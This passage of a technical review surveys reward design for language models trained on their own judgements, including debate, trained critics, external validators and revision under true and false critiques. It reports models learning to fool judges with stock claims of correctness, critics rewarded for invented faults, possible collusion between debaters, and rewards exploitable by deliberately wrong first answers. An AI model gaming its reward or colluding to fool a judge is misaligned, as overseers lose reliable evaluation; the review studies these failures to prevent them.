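Zhou's generator did not improve from its own approval, but other models have improved a great deal from theirs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a method they call RLME. The model solves a problem, then reads its solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". The same weights produce the solution and judge it, and they are updated throughout training.

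Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost exactly as it did for a second model trained on the known answers. The sharpening account predicts this for a capable base model that has not yet learned to use its abilities reliably. If Rentschler and Roberts had stopped there, the case for outside evidence would look weak.

They continued training, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions became formulaic, with stock claims of correctness in place of working. Adding three frozen judges from other developers and averaging the four scores made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, which agrees with Zhou's results for ensembles.

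In another test, the researchers put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable through the extended training when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined slightly when 1% did. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so 1% is only about 75.

Part of the reason may be that a logarithmic reward heavily penalizes confident rejection. Suppose the judge gives an honest solution a 0.7 probability of "Yes". A trick that makes wrong solutions convincing raises this to 0.99, but if the judge can see the right answer, the probability falls to 0.001. The trick then gains about 0.35 in reward on an ordinary problem and loses about 6.6 on one with a known answer. If 10% of problems have known answers, the average loss of 0.66 outweighs the average gain of 0.31. At 1%, the average loss is only 0.07, so the trick still increases the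 reward overall.

These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest the 1% result needs another explanation. Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting. This is plausible when the judge shares its weights with the model being trained. Longer runs would show whether 1% prevents the collapse or only delays it.

### How much outside evidence has been enough

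Other experiments in mathematics have needed labels for only a fraction of the problems. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on both labelled and unlabelled problems, using the model's majority answer as the label for each unlabelled one. Trained on 1,000 labelled problems alone, the model averaged about 39.4% on six mathematics tests, higher than the 38.3% that the best method without labels reached using 45,000 problems.

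Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems without selecting among them contributed only 0.6 points, while TraPO contributed 3.2 by choosing which ones to use. During training, it tracks how often the model's attempts match the label, or the majority answer where there is no label. It keeps the unlabelled problems whose match rate changes in a similar way to that of the labelled ones. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO beat ordinary training on 45,000 labelled problems. Developers may be able to reduce labelling further by choosing which problems to label, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does.

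Examples from people can also guide a model that writes its own problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a method in which the problem-writer sees up to five human examples at a time and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated problems. The human examples came from a collection of 232,000 questions in mathematics and other subjects. The table shows average scores on nine tests.

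| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Self-written problems only | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with 5% of the examples than General-Reasoner did with all of them, but the smaller model stayed well behind. That 5% is still about 11,600 examples, so even a small percentage can require a lot of human work.

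Outside evidence can also help without entering the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one model write short Python programs and predict their output. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The rewards for both tasks used either the true output or the model's own answers. Accuracy started at about 14%.

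| Rewards that used the true output | With the gate | Without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and predicting | 71% | 0.2% |
| Writing only | 67% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 67% | 0.7% |

With the gate, the model learned almost as well from agreement among its own predictions as from the true outputs. Without it, training failed even when the reward was based on the true outputs, because the training data filled up with programs whose output varied between runs. In a simpler language where every program has only one possible output, rewarding predictions against the true outputs prevented the collapse without a gate. The gate was therefore needed to ensure that each question had one answer, and much of the remaining success came from the model's existing knowledge of Python.

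When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the programs that failed the check through, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until a much larger share of failed programs got through, so a developer watching only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

The outside evidence also has to be correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an automated legal reviewer to raise its score. A data-loading fault had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, and the system deleted correct compliance rules to match the reversed decisions. Outside labels protect against the model's errors but introduce errors of their own, which optimisation will fit just as readily.

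Even correct evidence covers only what was tested. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a series of updates can raise a limited test score every time while true performance falls every time. For example, each update might fix one tested case and break two untested ones. They also prove that no automatic procedure can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the procedure on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Ordinary training need not produce anything like this worst case, but the possibility is a reason to keep adding new checks instead of relying on a fixed set.

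In the experiments so far, between 1% and 10% of known answers kept self-judging stable on school-level word problems, and 1,000 to 4,000 labelled problems supported training on harder mathematics. For predicting the output of short programs, a simple execution test was enough. All these tasks have short answers that a program can compare, and the base models already had much of the knowledge they needed. No comparable figure exists for open-ended work. DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on expert labels for proofs, but its developers did not publish how many. RLAC, a method that trains a generator against a critic, uses an external validator to check the faults the critic proposes.

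## The case for training against an opponent

A reference answer, a test suite and a frozen judge all stay fixed while the generator changes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add a safeguard to the training process. In every setup they tried, a model trained directly on a language-model judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge. Training on known answers gave the highest accuracy in the same study, so the warning matters most when the reward is flawed.

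A judge's flaws may also be easier to learn than the task itself. When rewards were based on known answers, the model earned much more reward on its training questions than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when a language model acted as the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of question, while a trick that fools the judge on one question may work on all of them.

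Supporters of adversarial training conclude that the judge needs help that improves along with the generator. They train a critic whose reward goes up when the generator's goes down. If the generator finds a new trick, the critic can earn reward by exposing it, even though the judge stays the same.

### A lie should be harder to defend than to expose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model's best strategy is to tell the truth. The researchers hoped that models would learn this strategy through self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself.

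One of their examples involves counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. It must divide its total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these counts is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The model must then divide that count the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

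In theory, this lets a weak judge supervise much stronger models. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge that only checks a single answer and its evidence can settle the problems in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is smaller.

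Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate version, an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

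The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The judge therefore never had to decide whether to believe a statement, as it would with a critic that writes in English and can make up its evidence.

### Faults that neither side can find

The prime-counting argument works because the honest debater can always tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that honest debaters often can't do this in practice. In debates between people on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

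A simplified version of one of their examples uses a large number whose prime factors nobody can find. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the square root. The opponent knows that one of the claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. The opponent can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

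*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that can be refuted, but only after a long time. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with hidden errors. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator that suspects a hidden error can give many claims low probabilities. If the prover cannot show that a particular probability is wrong, the estimator wins.

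The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but at 98% each, it has only a 13% chance. An honest prover with no better argument than this would lose. If the prover instead has three independent arguments that are each sufficient, lowering each argument's chance of being right from 90% to 88% lowers the conclusion's chance only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

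The rules therefore reject some true claims to keep out false ones. The researchers found that their original main theorem had the exact condition wrong, and they corrected it in the July 2026 version with a new definition of stability.

These theorems describe the best strategies, and training may not find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on training to move both models towards an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its strategy. It designs the game so that both models are honest at that equilibrium. But Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that models in prover-estimator games learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

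### What the critic earns

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a training experiment that used a simpler game. The generator answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and a frozen judge reads both. The judge then votes eight times on whether the answer is right. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

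The critic is rewarded for every vote against the answer, even when the answer is correct. If it confirms a correct answer and the judge votes for that answer all eight times, the critic earns nothing. If it invents a fault that persuades the judge to reject the answer in three of the eight votes, it earns 0.375. One of the prompts told the critic to confirm correct answers, but training on this reward overrode that instruction. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, both debaters choose their own answers and can agree with each other, so neither has to defend something false.

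The acceptance rates used earlier show when such a critic helps. Without a critic, the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. Suppose the critic talks the judge out of a share a of the correct answers it would have accepted, and a share b of the wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which drives the generator's learning, becomes

t(1 − a) − f(1 − b) = (t − f) + (bf − at).

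The critic helps only if bf is greater than at. But if a share p of the answers is correct, the critic's average reward is

1 − pt(1 − a) − (1 − p)f(1 − b),

which rises with a as well as b. The table applies this to a judge that the generator has already learned to fool, with t = 0.9, f = 0.85 and half of the answers correct.

| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Critic's reward |
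| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | – |
| More persuasive against wrong answers (a = 0.2, b = 0.6) | 72% | 34% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Equally persuasive against all answers (a = b = 0.6) | 36% | 34% | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The first critic restores most of the learning signal, but the second gets more reward and leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from. Debate training therefore depends on real faults being easier to demonstrate than invented ones, which keeps b well above a even though the critic is rewarded for raising both.

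Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may make false claims. They compare it to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever its merits. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer, so a false critique does harm only if it misleads the judge during training. This happened in early runs, and accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

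### What happened in Google DeepMind's experiment

The questions resembled those of the AIME, a competition for American school students. Half were for training and half for testing. One model played both roles under different prompts, and in each role it could reason privately before writing the text the judge saw. For each training example, the researchers chose one turn at random, such as the critique. The model wrote the earlier turns once and that turn several times, then learned from the differences in reward between the versions.

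In the baseline, the same frozen judge scored the generator's answers without a critic. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on the test questions peaked and then fell. The generator learned to write comments that imitated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

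One wrong answer the judge accepted was to a question about nine numbered letters. During the day, a boss puts the letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time in numerical order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

The generator answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left to type. It assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch, and counting these cases too gives 704. The generator added remarks that the logic was clear and that the judge would be able to follow it, but it did not check its assumption. A critic could have pointed out the missing cases in one sentence.

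With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If the judge accepts a share A of all answers, then

MCC = (t − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A))).

In the earlier example, MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.08 as f rises from 0.3 to 0.85. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer under debate.

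The table shows the highest accuracy that each method reached on the test questions.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

In the unrounded figures, training with debate gained 2.11 points over the baseline, and training with known answers gained 4.67. The researchers say that debate recovered 45% of the gap because its gain was 45% of the gain from known answers.

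That percentage is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another, and because the figure for known answers comes from a single training run. If that figure were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The comparison with the baseline is more reliable, since it combines four debate runs and three baseline runs. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

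The more useful result is that accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so stopping at the wrong moment would do little harm. With the baseline, a developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to answer questions. A baseline trained at the same slower pace would show how much the critic contributed. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which fits the claim that the opponent has to improve along with the generator.

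### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared the baseline, the usual debate, and a longer debate in which the generator could reply to the critique.

The judge's verdicts were most stable in the longer debate and least stable in the baseline, and accuracy followed the same order. With the extra round, the generator was nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs, the extra round made no difference with the stronger judge, probably because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts stable.

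Replies may matter more during training than in a single judgement. *When does debate help a weak judge?* examines debates on code and logic without training the models on the results. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the replies barely changed the quality of the verdicts. The paper recommends checking that the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge before using debate to produce rewards.

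In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as usual, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win. They describe this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than deceptive behaviour a model has learned.

Debate also solves only part of the circularity problem. The critic and the generator have the same weights, so the critic is likely to miss errors that come from a shared misconception. The method requires both roles to try to win, but Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They suggest starting debate training before a model is likely to do this.

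### A critic whose accusations someone checks

In debate, the critic's reward depends on whether the judge believes it. Two other methods also train the critic against an opponent, but use evidence to decide who wins. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one specific fault, and an external validator checks whether the fault is real. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a generator plants errors in correct solutions for a critic to find. The table compares the critic's reward in each method.

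| What the critic does | Debate | Validator checks the fault | Planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a real fault | Share of votes against the answer | 1 | +1 |
| Reports a fault in correct work | Share of votes against the answer | 0 | −1 |
| Approves correct work | Share of votes against the answer | Not an option | +1 |
| Approves faulty work | Share of votes against the answer | Not an option | −1 |

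*RLAC* addresses tasks in which an answer must meet a long list of requirements. For example, a biography should contain no false statements, and a program should handle every possible input. Let R(c) be 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. The answer is fully correct only if the smallest R(c) is 1. Checking every requirement is impractical or impossible, so the critic searches for one that the answer fails. Training teaches the generator to maximise the expected value of R(c) and the critic to choose c to minimise it. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

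With a reliable validator, a false critique cannot reduce a correct answer's reward, so t is always 1. If the critic finds a real fault in a share h of the faulty answers, then f is 1 − h, and the difference between the two rates is h. The generator's learning signal therefore depends on how often the critic finds real faults, and the critic gains nothing from a false critique. However, a faulty answer still earns full reward whenever the critic points to the wrong part of it.

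For biographies, the critic identifies a sentence and a short claim that it judges to be false. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, which prevents the critic from attributing to the generator something it didn't write. It then looks up the claim on Wikipedia. The researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, where precision is the share of facts that are correct.

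| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision | Checks during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The critic's main advantage is that training needed less than a fifth as many checks as when the validator checked every fact. Precision was only slightly higher. At first, precision fell slightly, to 64.1%, because the critic had not yet learned to find the obvious errors.

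Experiments with a smaller generator show that both the validator and the critic's training matter. When the researchers replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, precision fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. Precision reached 82.5% with a frozen critic and 81.7% with a trained one, but the generator that faced the frozen critic raised its score by writing fewer facts. It wrote only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 for the generator that faced the trained critic.

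By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the critic's accusations were still against correct facts, compared with about 81% of the frozen critic's. This is partly because the critic must name a fault even when a biography has none. In debate, each of these false accusations could have won votes, but here the validator rejected them and the generator kept its reward.

The same method works on computer programs, where the critic proposes an input on which it predicts the program will fail. The validator runs that input through the program and a reference solution, then compares the outputs. In one comparison, a generator trained this way on 2,000 problems averaged 56.6% across several programming benchmarks, compared with 55.1% without this training and 55.9% after training on about 22,000 problems with a fixed set of tests. The gain is small, but the critic reduced the number of test runs from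 7.86 million to 192,000.

A frozen critic was easier to evade on this task too. The share of its proposed inputs that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

Both tasks rely on evidence from outside the game. Wikipedia works well for biographies of people it covers, but many claims in an original research report would not appear there. For programs, the reference solutions came from another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the researchers kept those that did well on existing test cases. If a reference solution handles an unusual input wrongly, the validator will reward the critic for a false accusation and penalise a generator that got it right. The researchers report that the solutions they kept were 99.7% accurate on the existing tests, but the critic looks for inputs those tests may have missed.

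### A generator that plants errors

Chen and colleagues trained a step-by-step critic for mathematics, which they call Self-Play Critic. Unlike the other generators described here, theirs is meant to make mistakes. It rewrites a correct step from a solution to include a subtle error, and the critic then has to decide whether the step is right.

To check whether the generator introduced an error, the researchers have another model, the solver, finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They count the altered step as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. If a change were harmless and the solver still succeeded 75% of the time, four independent attempts would all fail only about 0.4% of the time.

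The generator earns +1 if its altered step makes the solver fail and fools the critic. It earns −1 if the critic catches the error or if the solver still succeeds. The second penalty matters because a harmless change would easily get past the critic. When the researchers left out the examples with this penalty, only 12.1% of the generator's altered steps made the solver fail. With those examples, the share rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds.

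The critic earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. If it saw only planted errors, it could win every time by objecting to everything, so it also sees correct steps. After two rounds, its average accuracy on ProcessBench, a collection of human-checked solutions, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

On another set of human-labelled steps, the critic caught 74.2% of wrong steps before the game and objected to 32.2% of correct ones. After one round, it caught 86.1% but objected to 40.6% of correct steps. After the second, it caught 76.9% and objected to 25.2% of correct steps. The first round had mainly made the critic more likely to object, while the second left it better than at the start on both measures.

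The game had to be fairly even for this to work. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When the researchers trained on games between these two, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then trained instead on games between the new generator and the original critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time, and this produced the final accuracy of 77.7%. So an opponent that improves too slowly can be a problem for the critic, just as a frozen critic is for the generator.

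The trained critic also helped other models solve problems. A 32-billion-parameter model rewrote any step the critic rejected, and its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. A smaller model that already reasoned at length improved from 87.7% to 92.3% on the same problems, but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on the 2024 AIME.

The method needs human labels for individual steps at the start, although Chen and colleagues describe it as removing that need. They prepared the generator with pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset, and the critic with about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched human labels. The game also needs problems with known answers so that the researchers can check whether the solver succeeded. The critic can still earn +1 by rejecting a wrong step for the wrong reason, a problem shared by the earlier rewards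 for correct verdicts.

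## Training a model to revise under true and false critiques

In adversarial revision, the generator answers a question, reads a critique that may be true or false, and then decides whether to keep or change its answer. Training rewards it for fixing real errors and for keeping correct answers, so a false critique does harm only if the generator accepts it. In debate, the judge decides whether to accept a criticism, and even with a rebuttal round the generator can only argue its side.

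### What a model loses by giving way

Early work on self-correction, such as *Self-Refine* (2023), had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers with no outside check. Later experiments found that this could make answers worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which self-correction lowered accuracy once researchers removed the known answers that had guided it. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, described in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), models often gave up correct answers when simply asked "Are you sure?"

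Abbasloo and Cheng tested how models respond to actual arguments. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, each answered 327 questions, read arguments against their answers from 17 challengers, and answered again. The challengers ranged from small open models to leading commercial ones and included the model being tested. When the model's first answer was right and the challenger's was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the model was wrong and the challenger was right, Qwen ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%, so Gemma usually gave up its first answer whether or not the challenger was right.

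Deferring to a critic can raise a model's accuracy if the critic knows more than the model. Across all 17 challengers, Gemma's accuracy rose from about 40% to 52%, because many of them were better at the questions than Gemma was. But when each model read its own critique, Gemma's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 30.9% and Qwen's from 68.2% to 60.5%. A self-judging model is in the same situation, since its critic knows no more than it does.

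### A critic that made a search worse

In November 2026, Du and colleagues measured the harm a critic can do in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good way to build a predictive model. Each of their searches could choose among 96 configurations, such as different types of model and settings, and could try eight. After each trial, a language model read the results so far, commented on them and named the next configuration to try. The researchers had trained and scored every configuration in advance, so they could compare four versions of the search on identical results:

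- With no critic, the program chose each configuration at random.
- A second random search, with a different random seed, repeated the first.
- With the real critic, the language model guided the choices.
- An oracle always chose the untried configuration with the best validation score, which gave an upper limit.

The score was the AUC, the probability that the finished model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. It typically scored about 0.03 lower, but on the Adult dataset the score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even the oracle beat random choice by less than 0.008 on every dataset, so the possible gain from using a critic was much smaller than the possible loss.

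The program always kept the best configuration it had found, so bad advice could only waste trials. In one run on Adult, the critic found a strong configuration in the first round and praised it in every later round, while proposing steadily worse ones. A model that replaces its answer after each critique, however, can lose a good answer it already had.

Random mistakes did little damage, since a random choice is what the search would have made without a critic. Mistakes that all pointed the same way were costly. Du and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. In each round, the critic has a probability q of making a suggestion as good as the best of m random picks, and a probability w of making one that cannot improve the result. Otherwise its suggestion is no better or worse than a random pick. On average, T rounds are then worth

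T(1 + q(m − 1) − w)

random picks. The critic can help only if q(m − 1) is greater than w, and even then it may not. With q = 0.2, m = 3 and w = 0.5, for example, eight rounds with the critic are worth 7.2 random picks, so the search would do better without it.

The harm depended on the number of trials and the size of the critic. When the researchers allowed 20 trials among 250 configurations, the losses on Adult and a second dataset disappeared, and the loss on a third shrank from 0.080 to 0.004. Most larger critics did much less damage, although one with 70 billion parameters still caused losses of up to 0.031. The same model call produced both the comment and the next choice, so the experiment cannot show whether the harm came from bad criticism or from bad choices.

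Under one rule, the program chose the next configuration at random whenever a trial brought no improvement. Across six datasets, this raised its average from 0.0054 below random search to 0.0005 above it. The rule needs a score after every trial, which a model answering a question does not have. The training methods below try to teach the model to tell good criticism from bad by its content.

### A helpful critic and a misleading one

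*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic-discernment game that trains a model on both true and false critiques. The generator attempts a mathematics problem, and a program compares its answer with the known one. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents an error. The generator is not told which critic it is facing.

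The helpful critic earns a reward of 1 if the generator then corrects its answer, and the misleading critic earns 1 if the generator abandons a correct answer. The design therefore rewards false critiques, but only in a role where the program can already identify them as false.

Let C be 1 if the generator's first answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let C′ be the same for its revised answer. Its reward is

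C(C′ + η) + (1 − C)C′,

where η is a bonus for getting the answer right first time. Multiplying out gives C′ + ηC, so the generator simply earns a point for a correct final answer and a bonus for a correct first one. The reward does not mention resisting false critiques. The generator learns to resist them because it meets them only when its answer is right, and because the researchers balanced the training data. They used 10,000 examples each of correct first answers, successful resistance and successful correction, and trained the model to imitate them.

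After two rounds, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B had risen from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K word problems and from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH competition problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions, with the same budget and no critics, gave 87.2% and 50.8%, so the game added little to ordinary problem-solving. It helped more with finding errors. The model's accuracy at judging whether a given step of a competition solution was right rose from 55.4% to 67.5%.

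The researchers also asked the model to check its own answers, after giving the original and trained versions the same extra practice at self-correction. On GSM8K, checking lowered the original model's accuracy by 1.5 points and raised the trained model's by 0.7. Both critics were necessary for this improvement. On the competition problems, checking raised accuracy by 1.4 points after the full game, but lowered it by 0.5 after training with only the helpful critic and by 3.0 after training with only the misleading one. With a single critic, the model can win by treating every critique the same way, accepting them all if the critic is helpful or ignoring them all if it is misleading.

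In the full game, the generator could also learn to recognise which critic wrote a critique instead of checking its claim. The two critics train separately for opposite goals, so their writing may come to differ. The self-correction test involved no critic, so its results suggest that the generator learned more than this shortcut.

### Separate rewards for four outcomes

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, put the distinction between good and bad revisions into the reward itself. A model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives a short reply and answers again. The reply may challenge the answer, ask the model to verify it or express support, but it names no specific fault. The reward depends on both answers:

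R = 1.0 × [wrong → right] + 0.6 × [right → right] − 1.0 × [right → wrong] − 0.1 × [wrong → wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if that change occurred and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at one question, one with each outcome. The table compares the advantages GRPO would calculate under this reward with those under a reward based only on the final answer.

| First answer → final answer | Reward for final answer | Advantage | ReCrit reward | Advantage |
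| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong → right | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +1.15 |
| Right → right | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.63 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.48 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.30 |

A reward based only on the final answer treats an attempt in which the model abandons a correct answer the same as one in which it may never have known the correct answer. ReCrit's reward discourages the first about five times as strongly as the second.

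This difference matters only when GRPO compares attempts that began with different answers. If every attempt in the group revised the same correct answer, the only possible ReCrit rewards would be 0.6 and −1. After GRPO's rescaling, these give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Comparing several revisions of one first answer would therefore be another way to distinguish giving up a correct answer from never having had one.

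Xu and colleagues tested the method on chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after the reply rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward for the final answer, reached 40.5% with the 4B model. In a separate comparison with the 9B model, rewarding the final answer raised corrections from 2.8% to 3.9% of questions, but also raised surrenders from 2.7% to 3.7%.

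Part of the improvement came from a second trained model in the complete system, which takes the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. Without it, the 9-billion-parameter system scored 53.0%. Adding it raised corrections from 8.1% to 13.5% of questions, but also raised surrenders from 1.7% to 4.6%, so it did much more than format the answers.

The correctness labels came from other models. GPT-5.4 wrote questions and answers from passages in scientific papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded those it found faulty. The papers give the labels some basis outside the models, but an error that both models missed would end up in the answer key.

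ReCrit also gives a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.6 for being right throughout, so a model could get a higher reward by getting its first answer wrong. The researchers limited this risk by concentrating the training on the second answer. The smaller model's first answers were less accurate than the untrained model's on all three tests, by 0.4 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The larger model's first answers were at least as accurate as the untrained model's.

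### A model that argues against itself

In the method that Abbasloo and Cheng call self-disagreement, a model first answers a question. The same model, under a separate prompt, then acts as a challenger and argues against that answer, even if it looks correct. Finally, the model reads the argument, judges whether the challenger's answer is right, and gives a final answer. Training never rewards the challenger's argument, so the model gets no reward for making a false critique persuasive.

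Let F, V and S be 1 if the first answer, the verdict and the final answer are correct, and 0 otherwise. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, the reward is

R = bS + 0.4V + F − 0.5P.

P is 1 if the model abandons a correct answer or ends up wrong after rejecting a correct challenger. The multiplier b is 2 if the first answer and the challenger's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. The table gives the reward for five outcomes, assuming the verdict matches what the model then does.

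| First answer | Challenger's answer | Final answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |

The first and last rows show how the model could exploit the reward. If it knows the right answer, it can give a wrong one on purpose, wait for a challenge that also misses the right answer, and then "correct" itself. This earns 2.4, the same as giving the right answer throughout, because the doubled credit for the final answer makes up for the credit lost on the first.

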